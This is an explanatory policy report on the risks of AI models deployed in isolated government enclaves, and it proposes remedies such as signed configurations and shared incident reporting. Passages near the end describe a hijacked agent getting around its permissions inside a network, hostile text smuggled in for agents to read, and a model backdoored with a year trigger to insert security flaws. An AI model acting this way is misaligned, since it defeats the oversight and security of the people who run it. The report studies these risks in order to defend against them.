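| Government-run copy behind an air gap | The enclave's administrators and the agency's overseers | Administrators, once the vendor supplies a new version | Administrators |
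| Open-weight model run by one unit | The unit, and anyone it reports to | The unit, which can also retrain it | The unit, or whoever controls its network |
| Model on a device in the field | The operator, and others once the device reconnects | Technicians, usually back at base | The operator if the link works; otherwise only limits set in advance |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows only cloud deployment.

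Real systems don't always fit one row. Claude Gov runs on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners, so a partner may have access that Anthropic lacks. The same vendor can also have different powers over different models. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off the NSA's access to Mythos in June. Anthropic could not have cut off access to Claude Gov in the same way.

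### Why agencies isolate AI

The most obvious reason to run AI inside a closed network is secrecy. An analyst's requests reveal what the agency wants to know, and a model that searches American networks for weaknesses produces a list of them that an adversary would want.

An isolated system also keeps working when outside links fail. A ship that loses its satellite connection can still use a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that runs in a distant data centre.

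The third reason is freedom from outside interference. In March the Pentagon told the California court that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government enclave, and that its staff can't log in to change or stop the model, see how the department uses it, or operate any monitoring software. If the department lets cleared Anthropic engineers in, they work under its supervision.

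The evidence for this claim is good, although the company making it is fighting a blacklisting and has every reason to play down its own power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that nobody had rebutted it. Under Secretary Michael warned of a shutdown in his court declaration of 17 March but not in his next one, a week later.

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyers answered the April filing with a similar argument, that Anthropic could embed limits in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model and would need a different one within three months (Axios). In his majority opinion in September, he relied partly on Anthropic's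 theoretical ability to push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The word "push" overstates that ability, since Anthropic can only offer a new version, which the department then tests and installs.

Isolation protects a running model from its vendor, but not from anything the vendor trained into it before delivery. It also prevents the vendor from helping when something goes wrong.

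### Late fixes

A vendor that runs one central copy of a model can fix a fault once for every customer. Behind an air gap, someone has to carry the fix across, scan it, test it, get it approved and install it, and someone else has to repeat the process in the next enclave.

Faults in the model itself take longest to fix because Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has to replace the whole model with a newly trained one, and the cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it. The testing is valuable, but until it is finished, the faulty model may stay in use.

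Suppose that 40 enclaves run the same agent, and that each has a 90% chance of installing a fix within a month:

```
40 × 10%  = 4 enclaves out of date, on average
0.9^40    = 0.0148, so about a 1.5% chance that all 40 are current
```

If the enclaves that missed the deadline each have the same 90% chance of installing the fix in the second month, the chance that all 40 are current rises to 67%, though another fix may be out by then. For a 90% chance that all 40 are current within one month, each would need about a 99.7% chance of installing the fix on time.

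The calculation assumes that delays are independent. If all 40 wait for the same approval office, they will tend to be late together. The average is still four, but in a bad month all 40 could be late.

Attackers are getting faster at exploiting delays in installing security fixes. A published fix shows them where the flaw was, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos turned fixes for Windows into working attacks within hours. Even before such models existed, the WannaCry attack of May 2017 disabled hospital computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. A delay is less dangerous on a closed network than on the open internet because an attacker must first get in, but an insider or a hijacked AI agent already has access.

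The Pentagon doesn't publish how quickly its enclaves install fixes. Its 5 March order to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks allowed 180 days, which gives a rough idea of its speed. Replacing a vendor is much harder than installing a fix, but officials evidently didn't expect to change every network in a few weeks, even for what they called an urgent security risk.

While they wait, administrators can withdraw a faulty agent's permission to use the affected tool. They can do this within minutes, provided that somebody has told them about the fault.

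### Settings that drift apart

Michael's March memorandum warned that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic added new data. A deployed copy can't drift this way, because its weights don't change. But the software and records around it change differently in each enclave, which engineers call configuration drift.

Take two copies of the agent that isolates suspicious computers, six months after both started with the same approved settings. The details are invented:

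| Setting | Approved | Enclave A | Enclave B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1, because an old tool doesn't work with 3.2 |
| Approver for isolating a server | Duty officer | Duty officer | None, since an exercise in March |
| Asset list | Updated weekly | Updated weekly | Last updated in June |
| Filter for hostile text | On | Off, because it blocked malware reports | On |

Each change probably made sense to the person who made it, but neither enclave now runs the system the testers approved. A commander who asks whether "the agent" needs approval to isolate a server will get a different answer from each enclave. Ten on/off settings give staff 1,024 possible combinations, and probably nobody has tested more than a few.

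No one has published measurements of configuration drift in classified AI systems. Such drift is common wherever administrators change computers by hand, and Cyber Command's "home brew" projects have different settings from the start.

### Exceptions that become normal

For an exercise, Enclave B stopped requiring an approver for the agent's actions, and it never restored the rule. Nothing bad happened in the first week, and after a few months new staff assumed the agent had always worked without an approver.

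The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed completely.

This is more likely on a closed network because few outsiders see the exception and ask why it exists. A long run without accidents may also be weak evidence that the exception is safe. If the agent wrongly tries to isolate a vital server about once a year, it is quite likely to run for six months without an approver and not make that mistake.

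In principle, the remedy is simple: whoever grants an exception can set an end date, after which the software restores the normal rule. Many official waiver powers lack this feature, including those of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board and Homeland Security's chief AI officer, so a local commander who leaves an exception open would be following official precedent.

### Incidents that stay inside one enclave

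Suppose a particular phrase in a log file makes the agent disconnect the wrong computer, and the phrase appears in each enclave's logs about once every five years. Staff in any one enclave will see a single odd event, restart the agent and move on. Across 40 enclaves, the fault occurs about eight times a year, enough to show a pattern if somebody collects the reports.

Classification makes incident reports difficult to collect. Agencies can copy information from a less secret network to a more secret one fairly easily, often through a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Moving it the other way usually requires a review to remove secrets. Staff in a top-secret enclave can therefore receive a warning quickly but may take weeks to send one. They may also prefer not to send it, because the report would reveal a mistake and could delay a project whose leaders have to show monthly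 progress.

The vendor usually hears even less about faults. If the department doesn't report one in Claude Gov, Anthropic can't remove it from the next version, and every other customer may receive it too.

Anthropic's test incidents show how easily this happens even in one company. Anthropic did not disclose the January break-in until September, after it had reported three others with the same underlying fault. An alarm in January might have prevented some of the other three.

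People also withhold warnings about each other. In 2023 Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard posted top-secret documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen his suspicious behaviour but had not fully reported it.

### Misuse that nobody outside can detect

Anthropic can look for misuse across the many customers of its public products, which is how it caught hackers using Claude in September 2025. It cannot do this for Claude Gov. If an agency used the model to track Americans in bulk, the company would probably learn of it from a leak or a lawsuit.

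A vendor that hears about a use by chance may now hesitate to ask questions. Michael's memorandum gave as one reason for blacklisting Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this claim was based on a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law or about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection.

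Agencies have a good reason not to let vendors monitor how their AI is used, because a company's employees shouldn't decide who may know about a secret operation. But someone outside the unit should be able to review that use. An inspector general can do this without giving the vendor access, if logs exist and the inspector knows about the system. A small unit's downloaded model may not be on any list, particularly since NSPM-11 ended the yearly inventory of high-impact uses.

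### Rules written for another mission

NSPM-11 directs agencies to share customised AI across the national security enterprise "to support multiple missions where possible". Sharing saves money, and a system that another agency has already tested may be safer than a new one. The risk is that the shared system's rules still reflect the mission it was originally customised for.

Sometimes a model's built-in rules are too strict, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude. Limits that make sense for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct a scientist who studies dangerous diseases. Ordinary Claude models may also refuse to handle classified documents, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with them.

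When rules are too strict, users notice the refusals and complain, as they did in that case. Rules that are too loose are more dangerous because the work appears to go smoothly. For example, a base hospital might copy the Army's agent for isolating infected laptops. The agent's rules let it act alone because losing a laptop for ten minutes is only a nuisance in an office. At the hospital, the same rules might let it disconnect a similar-looking computer that controls the drug supply for an intensive care ward.

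The same problem can arise with privacy. A summary tool for foreign military messages may have a simple filter for American names, because few appear in those messages. If the agency starts using the tool on a collection that includes many Americans, the filter will miss far more people, even though nobody has changed a setting.

### Whether isolation contains a capable model

Reports about Mythos in June 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that classified systems are hard for a model behind an air gap to attack. Many people also assume that such a model can't do much harm outside its own network.

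The accounts differ in strength. The official who told the Associated Press that Mythos found weaknesses within hours was describing a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that the test was a red-team exercise, not a breach from outside. Senator Warner's stronger claim of break-ins is second-hand, because he attributed it to General Rudd, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*.

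The general claim that the NSA uses Mythos to look for flaws is better supported. Several news organisations reported it, and eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* adds that the agency was comparing the model with other tools and was impressed by its speed. Nobody has published which classified systems the model examined, how serious the flaws were, or what access it had at the start, and no public account describes it crossing an air gap.

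The tests are therefore weak evidence that a model could escape from a closed network, but fairly good evidence that it could move around inside one. An agent in an enclave already has an account, a connection and some knowledge of the neighbouring machines. If it can also find flaws within hours, it may soon get around its permissions after being hijacked. On a network as widely shared as JWICS, it could do a great deal of damage without reaching the internet.

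Harmful material can also cross an air gap in either direction. In 2008 an infected flash drive at an American base in the Middle East spread malicious software to both classified and unclassified military networks, an episode that helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command. Modern enclaves need regular deliveries of updates and documents, any of which could carry hostile text for an AI agent to read. An agent's mistakes can also spread beyond the enclave if staff install code it wrote on another network.

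Isolation is still worth having because it makes the model's weights harder to steal, keeps most attackers away from the agent, and limits where a runaway program can go. But it doesn't replace permissions, monitoring and fixes inside the enclave, and staff who believe the air gap protects them may put less effort into all three.

### Swapping models, including Chinese ones

Cyber Command wants to be able to replace a model quickly. Brigadier General Novotny told Axios in April that the infrastructure for this should be able to run even an open-source Chinese model, in case operators ask for one. There is no public evidence that the command has used a Chinese model in an operation.

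Swapping lets the command replace a model that has a serious fault or whose vendor falls out with the government. An operator might also want a Chinese model to study how adversaries use it, or because it refuses fewer requests, as DeepSeek R1 did in FitzGerald and colleagues' tests.

But each time a command swaps models, it can no longer rely on what it learned about the old model's behaviour, so the testers have to start again. If an enclave's models change every few weeks, its staff will either spend most of their time testing or run systems that nobody has tested properly.

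A unit using an open-weight model also has no vendor to call. It can inspect and retrain the weights, but nobody can read them well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Such a trigger would work just as well behind an air gap, because it needs no message from outside.

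The government's position on foreign models is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. A Chinese developer could train hidden limits into a model just as an American one could, and the Chinese government could order it to. Under NSPM-11, the White House policy Trump signed after Novotny's interview, no adversary may have the ability to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. A hidden trigger would give an adversary that ability even in a local copy with no remote off switch.

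A reasonable compromise is to let the command study foreign models in a sandbox, without tools or access to real networks. Using one as an agent on a military network would require much stronger evidence than a set of tests that found no problems.

### Remedies

As one remedy, NSPM-11 ordered the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the NSA's director to start exchanges of AI data and models by 3 October, which staff could reach from several enclaves. Officials have not said publicly whether the exchanges are running. A good exchange would hold one approved copy of each model, with its test results, known faults and latest fixes. Enclaves would then get updates sooner and would not each have to find the same fault.

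The exchange would also make enclaves more alike, so if somebody slips a bad model into it, all 40 may install that model. The exchange should release each new version to a few enclaves first and keep the old one available. It can't determine whether a model suits a new mission, so each entry should describe the mission the model's rules were written for.

Signed configurations deal with drift. A central office calculates a fingerprint of the model, instructions, tool list and rules, and signs it with a secret digital key. Before the agent starts, local software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature, without needing an outside connection. This check would immediately catch Enclave B's missing approver. The asset list changes too often to be signed this way, so the office could instead require the list to be no more than a week old.

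A signature proves only that the settings are the approved ones, and the office may have approved bad settings. An administrator with full control of the machine may also be able to turn the check off. The signing key becomes a valuable target, because whoever steals it can approve anything. If a defensive agent fails the check during an attack, shutting it down could be worse than letting it run with a small unapproved change, so the software might raise an alarm and suspend only the affected tool.

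Common incident reporting would probably bring the most benefit for the least money. NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response doesn't include telling anyone else about the incident. A useful report could give just the model version, the configuration's fingerprint, the kind of failure and whether it caused harm. Leaving out the mission and the target would make the report easier to declassify and, where appropriate, to pass to the vendor.

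Persuading people to report mistakes is difficult. American pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a similar arrangement might work for operators whose AI agents make honest mistakes. It shouldn't protect someone who deliberately used an agent to spy on an ex-partner. The body that receives the reports needs clearances for every enclave and enough independence to publish any uncomfortable patterns it finds, at least within the government.

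Central minimum rules would prevent the worst local exceptions while leaving room for differences between missions. An action would need to pass two checks:

```
action goes ahead = central rules allow it AND local rules allow it
```

The hospital could then require a doctor's approval before the agent isolates any computer on a ward, but no enclave could turn off its logs or remove the approver for irreversible actions. A commander who needed to loosen a central rule would have to request a signed exception with an end date.

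The method works less well where nobody can say which rule is stricter. Requiring approval before isolating a laptop restrains the agent more, but it also gives an intruder more time. Central rules should leave such choices to the local commander and cover only matters like records, identity checks and expiry dates. NSPM-11 calls for a joint strategy that sets "baseline AI security practices", which could supply some of these central rules. But security practices alone would not stop an enclave's staff from using a well-protected agent for a purpose its original approvers never considered.
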